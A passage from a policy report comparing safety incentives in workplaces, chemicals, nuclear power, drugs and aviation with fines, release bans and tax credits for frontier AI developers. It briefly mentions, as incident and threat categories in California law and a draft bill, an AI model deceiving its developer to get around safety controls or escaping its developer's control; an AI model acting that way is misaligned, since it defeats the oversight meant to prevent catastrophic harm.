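In Ontario, the public insurer pays firms for completing safety topics of their choice. Payments are typically $1,000 to $50,000 per topic, according to Workplace Safety North's *Health and Safety Excellence Program*. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms and similar non-participants for four years, and found limited evidence of an overall effect. Once the researchers excluded COVID-19 claims, injuries that kept people off work were 19% lower than expected in manufacturing and 8% lower in larger firms. There was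 no apparent reduction in healthcare, construction or smaller firms. When a study looks at many subgroups, a few may show an effect by chance, so these differences need confirmation.

Certification by private auditors has a better record. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard that requires certain safety procedures. Certified workplaces were already safer than comparable ones before certification. The researchers matched them with similar workplaces, compared how each group changed, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%. Buyers can therefore use the certificate to identify safer workplaces, and certification also seems to improve safety. Matching can't rule out that managers seek a certificate just when they have decided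 to take safety seriously, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The contrast with Pennsylvania suggests that checking matters more than the form of the reward. A firm could collect the insurance discount while running its committee badly. Certification can fail in the same way, but an outside auditor at least has to visit before issuing a certificate.

### Self-regulation with and without a threat

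American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to sign the code, but for many years it did not require outside audits or punish members that ignored it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than others in their line of business, whereas the workplace programmes had attracted better performers. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

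Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an even worse result. After trying to correct for which firms joined, they estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In a companion paper, however, they found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, an industry can be trusted more with risks it shares than with risks that fall mostly on others.

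Nuclear operators built a stronger system. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experts, many of them from other power companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams grade the plant, and INPO shares the grade with the heads of the other companies but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grade when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up both INPO and the insurer with its power to shut a plant down.

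Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how these pressures worked together at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had achieved little until the regulator used its power, but INPO could then press for a change of leadership that a government agency might have hesitated to demand.

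Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell steeply during the 1980s and 1990s. This is encouraging, but every American operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. The regulator was also tightening its rules, and operators were gaining experience. The companies had unusually strong reasons to help each other, because most sold electricity in separate regions and one more serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

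### The tax credit for rare-disease drugs

The best-known tax credit for neglected research comes from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Before the law, companies had little reason to develop drugs for so few patients. The law let them subtract half the cost of clinical trials from their tax bills, and gave each approved drug seven years without a direct competitor for that disease. Companies brought roughly ten such drugs to market in the decade before the law, and hundreds have won approval since.

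Those totals don't show how much the law contributed, because biotechnology advanced rapidly over the same period. Yin (2008), in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, accounted for this by comparing trials for rare diseases with trials for somewhat more common ones, which shared the scientific progress but not the law's benefits. The law increased the annual number of new trials by 69%. The study measures the effect of the whole package, so it doesn't show how much came from the credit and how much from the protection against competitors.

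Even a successful credit pays for a lot of work that would have happened without it. If 100 trials would have taken place anyway and the law adds 69, companies claim the credit on all 169. When the credit covers half of each trial, the government pays for the equivalent of 84.5 trials to get 69 extra, or about $1.22 for every additional dollar of research. That cost is higher if some of the extra trials resulted from the protection from competitors. In 2017 Congress cut the rate from 50% to 25%, which its tax analysts expected to save about $32.5 billion over ten years.

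Companies also found ways to qualify with drugs that weren't neglected. A 2017 Kaiser Health News investigation found that more than 70 of roughly 450 drugs with orphan approval had first reached the market as treatments for common conditions. They included the cholesterol drug Crestor and the arthritis drug Humira, both among the world's best sellers. Finding a new use for an existing drug can help patients, so this isn't always abuse, but it shows that companies respond to how a category is defined. A company can also divide a common disease into subtypes, each rare enough to qualify. Yin (2009) found that a large part of the law's effect on research came from such subdivisions, some of which led to better-targeted treatments.

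The government had a fairly easy task here because officials could count patients, and a separate agency decided whether each drug worked before anybody could sell it. A credit for safety research would have no such check unless somebody created one.

### Limits on liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. At the time, insurers wouldn't cover the worst case, and companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance. Today each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments provide about $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress decides what to do. For comparison, the Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at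 close to $200 billion.

In return, operators must buy the insurance, contribute to the shared fund and, after a serious accident, waive certain legal defences, so that victims needn't prove negligence. The law also applies only to an industry that needs a licence and faces permanent supervision. The shared fund gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety, as INPO's founders understood. But careful and careless owners contribute the same amount, so the fund does little to reward a company for its own precautions.

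No study seems to isolate the law's effect on reactor safety. The law covers every commercial reactor, so researchers have no uncovered reactors for comparison. Economists have mainly tried to estimate the size of the subsidy the cap represents, and their results differ widely. An operator also has a strong reason to avoid accidents even if it never pays a victim, because it could lose the reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. By contrast, an AI developer whose system harms strangers might keep its computers and most of its customers.

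The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the legal liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products or services. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security with evidence that its technology works. If the department approves the technology, the company must carry a set amount of insurance, and its liability after a terrorist attack can't exceed that amount. Courts can't award punitive damages against it. A higher level of approval also gives it a defence that can defeat a claim. Unlike Price-Anderson, the law ties protection to an official judgement about each product.

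Nobody knows whether this has made anyone safer. The protection applies only after an attack that the department has declared terrorism, so courts have had almost no chance to test it. The hotel company MGM invoked the law after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, but settled with the victims for up to $800 million before a court decided whether the law applied. Approvals may have encouraged companies to sell more security products, but nobody has shown that the products are better than they would otherwise have been.

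The evidence from small aircraft is clearer. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes above and below that age and found that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 14% in the chance of an accident. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans, apparently because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. So a liability shield can improve safety when the people who lose their right to sue can also prevent the accident. This could apply to a business that uses an AI model carelessly, but bystanders can't protect themselves in the same way.

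### Protection for people who report incidents

Aviation regulators offer another kind of reward, leniency in exchange for information. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood the instructions for landing. Six weeks earlier, another airline's pilots had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their company, but nobody warned other airlines.

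The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it waives the penalty, provided the pilot reported it within ten days, acted unintentionally and has no recent violations. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and the FAA can still punish recklessness.

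People do use systems that protect those who report errors. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists, describes how Denmark began protecting air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other then rose from 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number rose because controllers stopped hiding such cases, not because flying had become more dangerous, and the authorities had roughly three times as many cases to learn from.

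It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved too. The case for these systems rests mainly on reasoning and on individual hazards that reports have exposed. The reasoning is fairly strong, since the regulator gives up almost nothing by offering the reward, usually only penalties for mistakes it wouldn't otherwise have discovered.

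### Comparing the studies

The designs differ greatly in how well they separate an incentive's effect from everything else:

| How researchers found a comparison | Where they used it | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Federal workplace inspections | The planned analysis narrowly missed statistical significance |
| Lottery with matched controls | California inspections | The controls didn't come from the draw |
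| Cutoff | Publicity about workplace fines | The result may not hold far from the cutoff |
| Changes over time within states | Fines on paper mills | Regulators choose when to fine, and did so only 24 times |
| Rare and more common diseases | Orphan drug law | The law combined several benefits |
| Participants and similar non-participants | Pennsylvania, Ontario, OHSAS 18001, Responsible Care | Firms that join may differ in motivation |
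| No adequate comparison | Voluntary Protection Programs, Performance Track, INPO, nuclear and anti-terrorism liability limits, aviation reports | Almost any explanation fits |

The best-designed studies in the table examine enforcement, partly because agencies sometimes choose whom to inspect by lottery but hardly ever choose whom to reward that way. The rewards were also small or never arrived, whereas a $48,000 fine came with bad publicity and the prospect of more fines. The evidence shows that credible enforcement improves compliance and that weakly supervised rewards often don't. It doesn't show that a large, well-audited reward would do worse than a fine. Companies responded strongly to the orphan drug law, the one case where they stood to gain a lot.

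Several programmes also combined rewards and punishments. An insurer and a regulator backed INPO's peer reviews. Leniency in aviation is valuable only because pilots could otherwise lose their licences, so a government needs the power to punish before it can offer leniency.

### Where AI differs

Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the federal lottery couldn't show whether a 3% reduction in injuries was real. No experiment on five or six frontier AI developers could detect an effect of that size. Regulators will have to design policy for those developers without a comparable trial, though they could run one on the much larger number of companies that adapt or use AI models.

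Having few companies may make deterrence easier. Every frontier developer would hear about a rival's fine, and evidence from the paper mills suggests that such news can matter more than the fine itself. But the mills had little reason to race each other. In the earlier models of a short race, a fine has little effect unless it is large compared with the prize, so the size of a fine could matter much more for AI developers than it did for mills discharging waste water.

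AI products can also change faster than a mill's. Regulators fined mills, on average, more than five months after the violation, when the mill was still making the same paper under the same permit. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the model. A penalty for releasing it would still warn other developers, but it would do little to correct the product, and the findings of the inspection that led to the penalty might not apply to the new model.

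The mills' permits also set a numerical discharge limit, which anybody could compare with a mill's actual discharge that month. AI has no settled equivalent. Performance Track is a better guide to what happens without such a limit, because its members chose their own goals and the agency advertised them as leaders, but nobody could verify that they were.

Most of these regulators could learn from repeated small failures. Injuries happen every day, so a factory inspector can find out within a few years whether a rule works. Some harms from AI, such as fraud or bad medical advice, are also frequent enough to count. But a catastrophe might happen only once, and years without one would be weak evidence that developers were careful rather than lucky. Nuclear and aviation regulators face a milder form of this problem and rely on near misses to learn about disasters that haven't happened yet. Protected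 reporting by developers and their employees is therefore more useful for frontier AI than its thin statistical record would suggest.

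## Fines, bans and blocked releases in AI law

American state laws make developers write and publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents, and their fines are mostly for failing to do so. European regulators can also fine a developer for failing to address a serious risk, and several American proposals would let the federal government or a judge stop a release. No AI law sets a numerical limit on danger like the pollution limits in the mills' permits.

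### The laws

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, so it can't avoid a fine by withholding evidence.

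The European Commission's *Article 101*, an official copy of the rules on fines, requires the Commission to find that a developer acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has had these powers for four months, so even an investigation that began on the first day might not have led to a fine yet.

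California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

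New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

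| Law | What can lead to a fine | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholding information or access, or ignoring an order to fix a problem | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents, or breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
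| New York RAISE Act | Missing reports or false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

Nobody has yet measured whether any of these laws makes AI safer. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. California will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, but the number of incidents will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous or, as with the Danish air traffic controllers, that people have stopped hiding their mistakes.

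### Fines for paperwork and fines for danger

A fine for failing to publish a report is very different from a fine for releasing a dangerous model. A developer that publishes a framework promising very little, keeps to it, and truthfully reports that its new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon has probably not violated SB 53. A developer with excellent safeguards could owe $1 million for reporting an incident a day late.

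SB 53 comes closest to penalising unsafe conduct when it fines a developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause development, for example, this rule would have required an explanation but not prevented the change. The rule also gives a company a reason to promise less, because it could be fined for breaking any promise it adds. Punishing companies for breaking voluntary pledges can have the same effect.

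The California law has another gap, in what counts as an incident. Developers have to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception, which they must report even if nobody is hurt, is a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that aviation regulators find so useful. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would make developers report any theft of a covered model, whether or not anybody was hurt.

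California considered penalising danger more directly in SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The EU's law is closer to that approach because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks as well as report on them. A European regulator can therefore object to a risk even if the developer has fully disclosed it. But the regulator has to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate, which is much harder than showing that a report is missing.

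### A reward inside the European law

The EU also offers a modest reward to developers who sign a voluntary code of practice, which describes in detail how to meet the Act's duties. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission concentrates on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025.

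The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This presumably helps a company that made an honest effort, though a broken commitment could count against it.

The EU's code resembles the EPA's Performance Track, but it has two advantages. Signatories are still subject to the full fines, and a company can't escape the law by refusing to sign. The reward for signing is simpler supervision, which costs the government little and may save it money. As with Performance Track, however, a careless company may receive too little scrutiny.

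### How much a fine hurts

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.006% of that quarter's revenue, or less than eight minutes' worth.

A fine based on turnover can be far larger, but the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, which can greatly reduce the fine for a company growing this fast. At its rate in the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $5.6 billion, and a 3% fine would be $168 million. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

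A safety precaution that delays a model can also be very expensive. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, so it lost only part of its revenue. The table shows the cost of the delay if Anthropic lost 1% or 10% of six weeks' revenue. Both percentages are guesses.

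| Cost to Anthropic | Amount | Time to earn it, at third-quarter 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's maximum for a repeated violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Six-week delay that loses 1% of revenue | $78 million | 10 hours |
| EU maximum, based on a year at the 2025 rate | $168 million | 22 hours |
| Six-week delay that loses 10% of revenue | $776 million | 4 days |
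| EU maximum, based on a year at the 2026 rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

A $1 million fine may still be enough to make a company publish a report, because writing one costs less than that and publishing it avoids an embarrassing court case. The $48,000 fines on paper mills were also small, and they worked. But if a developer's framework required a six-week delay that would cost it $78 million, the attorney general would have to prove 78 separate violations for the fines to match that cost, even if the state were certain to catch the developer skipping the delay.

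The European fine could deter the same developer, depending on how likely it is to be caught. If the maximum is $168 million and the delay costs $78 million, the chance of paying the full fine has to be at least 46%. If the delay costs $776 million, even a certain fine of $168 million isn't enough. These figures leave out whatever the company thinks it would gain by finishing first.

Blocking a release avoids this problem. A developer that can never release a model worth $10 billion loses $10 billion, so the penalty matches the model's value without anybody having to estimate it. Blocking a release also keeps a dangerous model away from the public, which a fine after release can't do. However, it doesn't prevent harm from a model that the company uses internally or that someone steals.

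### Proposals to block models

The United States had no federal law of this kind by early December 2026. In September, senators from both parties discussed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could also demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear which precautions would count as reasonable.

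The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the tests when Stan (2026) described the talks on 14 September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. President Trump suggested the same day that existing powers were enough. The bill's prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, suggests the White House may be unreceptive.

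Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower, bipartisan House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a harsher bill that would ban superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who break the rules.

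AI companies have made their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the official evaluator couldn't block a release under OpenAI's plan, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's. Anthropic's June framework would scale fines for missing tests and reports with a company's worldwide revenue, and increase them for repeated violations. It also lists stronger options, including fines for releasing models with inadequately controlled risks, a ban on further releases until the company fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

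Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The process would have three steps:

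1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, tests the model. If it finds such a danger, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing.
2. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC.
3. The judge decides whether to stop the release. No other federal agency can suspend the model.

TechSpot mocks the thresholds for apparently tolerating 49 deaths and $999 million in damage, but any threshold has this problem, and a model that could kill 49 people could usually kill 50. How a judge would interpret "could" matters more. The government could block almost any advanced model if a remote possibility is enough, but the department might never win if it has to show that a catastrophe is likely, since Anthropic itself has struggled to determine whether its models pose a serious biological risk. California's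 definition, which the draft resembles, refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", but a judge would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

In November Amodei outlined a broader plan for legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside companies with employee-like access. The government could also block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This addresses a danger that Anthropic's draft bill would largely miss, because a company can use a model for its own research without ever releasing it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted an experimental 14-day version of the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable".

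### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Companies signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the president on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

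The accord is much faster than the state laws. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any audits. But the accord doesn't fine a company that misses a deadline or ignores what its auditor finds. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had the same weakness, though the accord at least includes outside auditors. The accord's signatories have reason to stay on good terms with a government that buys their products and could regulate them more strictly. So the companies may well have auditors by the deadlines, but it is too early to know whether the auditors will change what the companies do.

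### Objections to fines and bans

One objection is that strict rules protect companies already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that it can afford and a new competitor can't. The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers only developers that train sufficiently large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

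Exemptions help startups, but not a company that has just crossed the threshold and must build a compliance department while competing with much richer rivals. The EU's fines can also fall harder on smaller companies. The maximum is never below €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it, compared with 3% for a giant, although the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate. These burdens can protect incumbents, which is bad for customers but not necessarily for safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a disaster is less likely when fewer firms are in the race.

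Another objection is that penalties will drive AI development abroad. The European law covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a company can't avoid it by moving its offices. It would have to give up its European customers, which is expensive for a large developer. But the law protects Europeans only from models sold in Europe, and a catastrophe caused by a model released elsewhere might still harm them.

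The objection is stronger against rules that slow down only American companies. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress could address the gravest threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead. That is plausible for a rule requiring a few days of tests, but less plausible for a 90-day wait if a foreign competitor is only three months behind. Amodei would respond by seeking a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. If that fails, the government will have to choose between a safer domestic industry and a larger lead, though a larger lead could also improve safety if the leading companies used the extra time to take precautions.

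The last objection is that a ban is too blunt. Once millions of people and businesses depend on a model, withdrawing it hurts them as well as the developer, so a regulator may hesitate even when the law clearly allows it. Developers that expect this hesitation won't take the threat of a ban seriously. Officials could also use the power too readily, perhaps to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to stop dangerous models, but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

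Graduated penalties are a partial answer. A regulator can first demand information, then order a correction, and block a model only if the company refuses. Blocking the next model is also easier than withdrawing the current one, because nobody depends on it yet. Anthropic's framework suggests preventing abuse by requiring the regulator to go to court, act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk, and treat equally capable models alike. These safeguards make the power harder to use in an emergency, so the framework would also allow temporary orders that expire unless a court upholds them. If the government is wrong, a temporary order costs a careful developer a few weeks of sales, which is serious in a close race but much less than the loss from a permanent ban.

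## Tax credits, public contracts and computing power for safer developers

Some penalties for AI developers are already law, but most rewards for safety are still proposals. The proposed rewards for careful developers include tax credits, priority for public contracts, computing power, and sites for data centres.

### A tax credit for safety research

A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on something the government wants. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would set that share at 25% for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish all findings that aren't too sensitive to release, and keep a public policy on how it handles risk. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would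 run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million. The proposal leaves unclear whether the 25% applies to all of that spending or only to the increase, which makes a large difference:

| Rule | Credit if spending stays at $100 million | Credit if it rises to $140 million | Gain from raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
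| 25% of all spending, with no baseline | $25 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | 0 | $35 million | $35 million |
| 25% of the increase only | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The first and last rules give the developer the same incentive to spend more, but the first costs the government $25 million more because it also subsidizes research the developer was already doing. The middle rule gives a stronger incentive but is easy to exploit. A developer that raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million would receive $25.25 million for $1 million of new research.

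The credit might also be much smaller than it sounds. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains the same proposal, takes 25% of $40 million and calls the resulting $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million of income saves only $2.1 million. A developer that makes a loss would save nothing that year, so Haykel suggests paying it the credit in cash or letting it sell the credit to another company.

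Last year's spending is easy to exceed in a fast-growing industry. If the developer would have spent $130 million anyway, a $10 million credit on the increase buys only $10 million of additional research, and the government pays for all of it. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and a company growing that fast could exceed last year's safety budget while spending a smaller share of its money on safety.

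The baseline also rises with the developer's own spending. A developer that raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million and keeps it there collects $10 million once and then nothing, although it spends an extra $40 million every year. If it alternated between $100 million and $140 million, it would collect $10 million every second year. For a developer that grows steadily, an extra dollar of research earns 25 cents now but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. The only gain is getting the money earlier, which is worth about 2 cents at an interest rate of 10%. The general US research credit had a similar flaw when it began in 1981, also at 25%, and Congress replaced its moving baseline in 1989. Fixing the baseline at $100 million for all ten years would solve this problem, but as the industry grew, the government would pay for more and more research that would have happened anyway.

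The credit would also require a safety framework, but this would add little because California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. The eight qualifying fields include research on "human-AI interaction", which could cover ordinary product design. The requirement to publish the research seems more useful, because rivals could use the findings and outside researchers could judge how relevant the work was to safety.

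The group began lobbying Republicans in March 2025 to put the credit in that year's budget law. Axios thought lawmakers would probably find the credit easier to accept than new regulation. But the law Congress passed in July left it out and instead let companies immediately deduct the cost of all domestic research, including research on making AI more capable.

### Credits for buyers and repayment after failures

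*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes combining a research credit with incentives for customers and a way to recover money from unsafe developers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. If the ratio is 100 to 1, a developer that spends $100 million on safety spends $10 billion on capability, and another $40 million for safety hardly changes the balance.

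The incentive for customers could be much larger, because it grows with sales. In his essay on rewards, Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% for using AI services that have passed a demanding safety certification. A business that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $100,000 by choosing a certified developer. If that developer sold $20 billion a year to eligible customers, the credit would be worth $2 billion a year to the developer and its customers together. That is 200 times the $10 million research credit. It would cost the government $2 billion a year, much of it for purchases that customers would have made anyway.

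This credit for customers could also influence foreign developers, because it reaches anyone who wants to sell to Americans and not only companies that pay American tax, as a research credit does. Arbel notes that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car companies redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. But a foreign developer could certify a version with strong safeguards for the American market and release the same model without them elsewhere. A percentage discount also does little to draw customers away from a model that is free to download.

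All of this depends heavily on the certificate. Arbel wants it to cover resistance to manipulation by users, deception by the model and misuse. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of the article, mentions standards from official bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

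The draft also included tax surcharges for preventable risks and would make developers repay earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure. The government would spend the money on independent safety research and better tests. Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If a developer has received $10 million, and a further precaution would cut its chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%, the precaution would save it an average of only $500,000 in repayments. The threat of repayment also gives the developer a reason to hide failures. A surcharge could be much larger, but it would effectively be a fine, and companies would presumably fight it as they fight other fines.

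Narotzki also expects that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI safety, and that companies could lobby for weaker standards or move abroad to avoid the penalties. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) also discuss problems of measurement and of activity escaping the tax, and conclude that AI taxes should match specific harms. That would be hard to do with a general surcharge on "unsafe" AI.

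### A safety charter for government suppliers

Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter". Developers that showed leadership on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research.

Priority could work as a price preference. If an agency treated charter members' bids as 10% lower, a member's bid of $105 million would count as $94.5 million and beat a nonmember's bid of $100 million. The public would pay $5 million more for a product from a safer company. But if every large developer joined the charter, the preference would cancel out among them and mainly keep smaller companies out.

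In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to encourage competition among AI suppliers, avoid depending on any one supplier, protect government data and favour American products. A separate memorandum required testing before agencies used AI for decisions with serious effects on people. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. These rules apply to the product an agency buys, so they don't reward a developer for being careful with its other models or for delaying a dangerous one.

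On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". This meant suppliers couldn't add their own safety limits beyond what the law already prohibited.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic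 couldn't see or stop the military's uses of Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all such restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and consider using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

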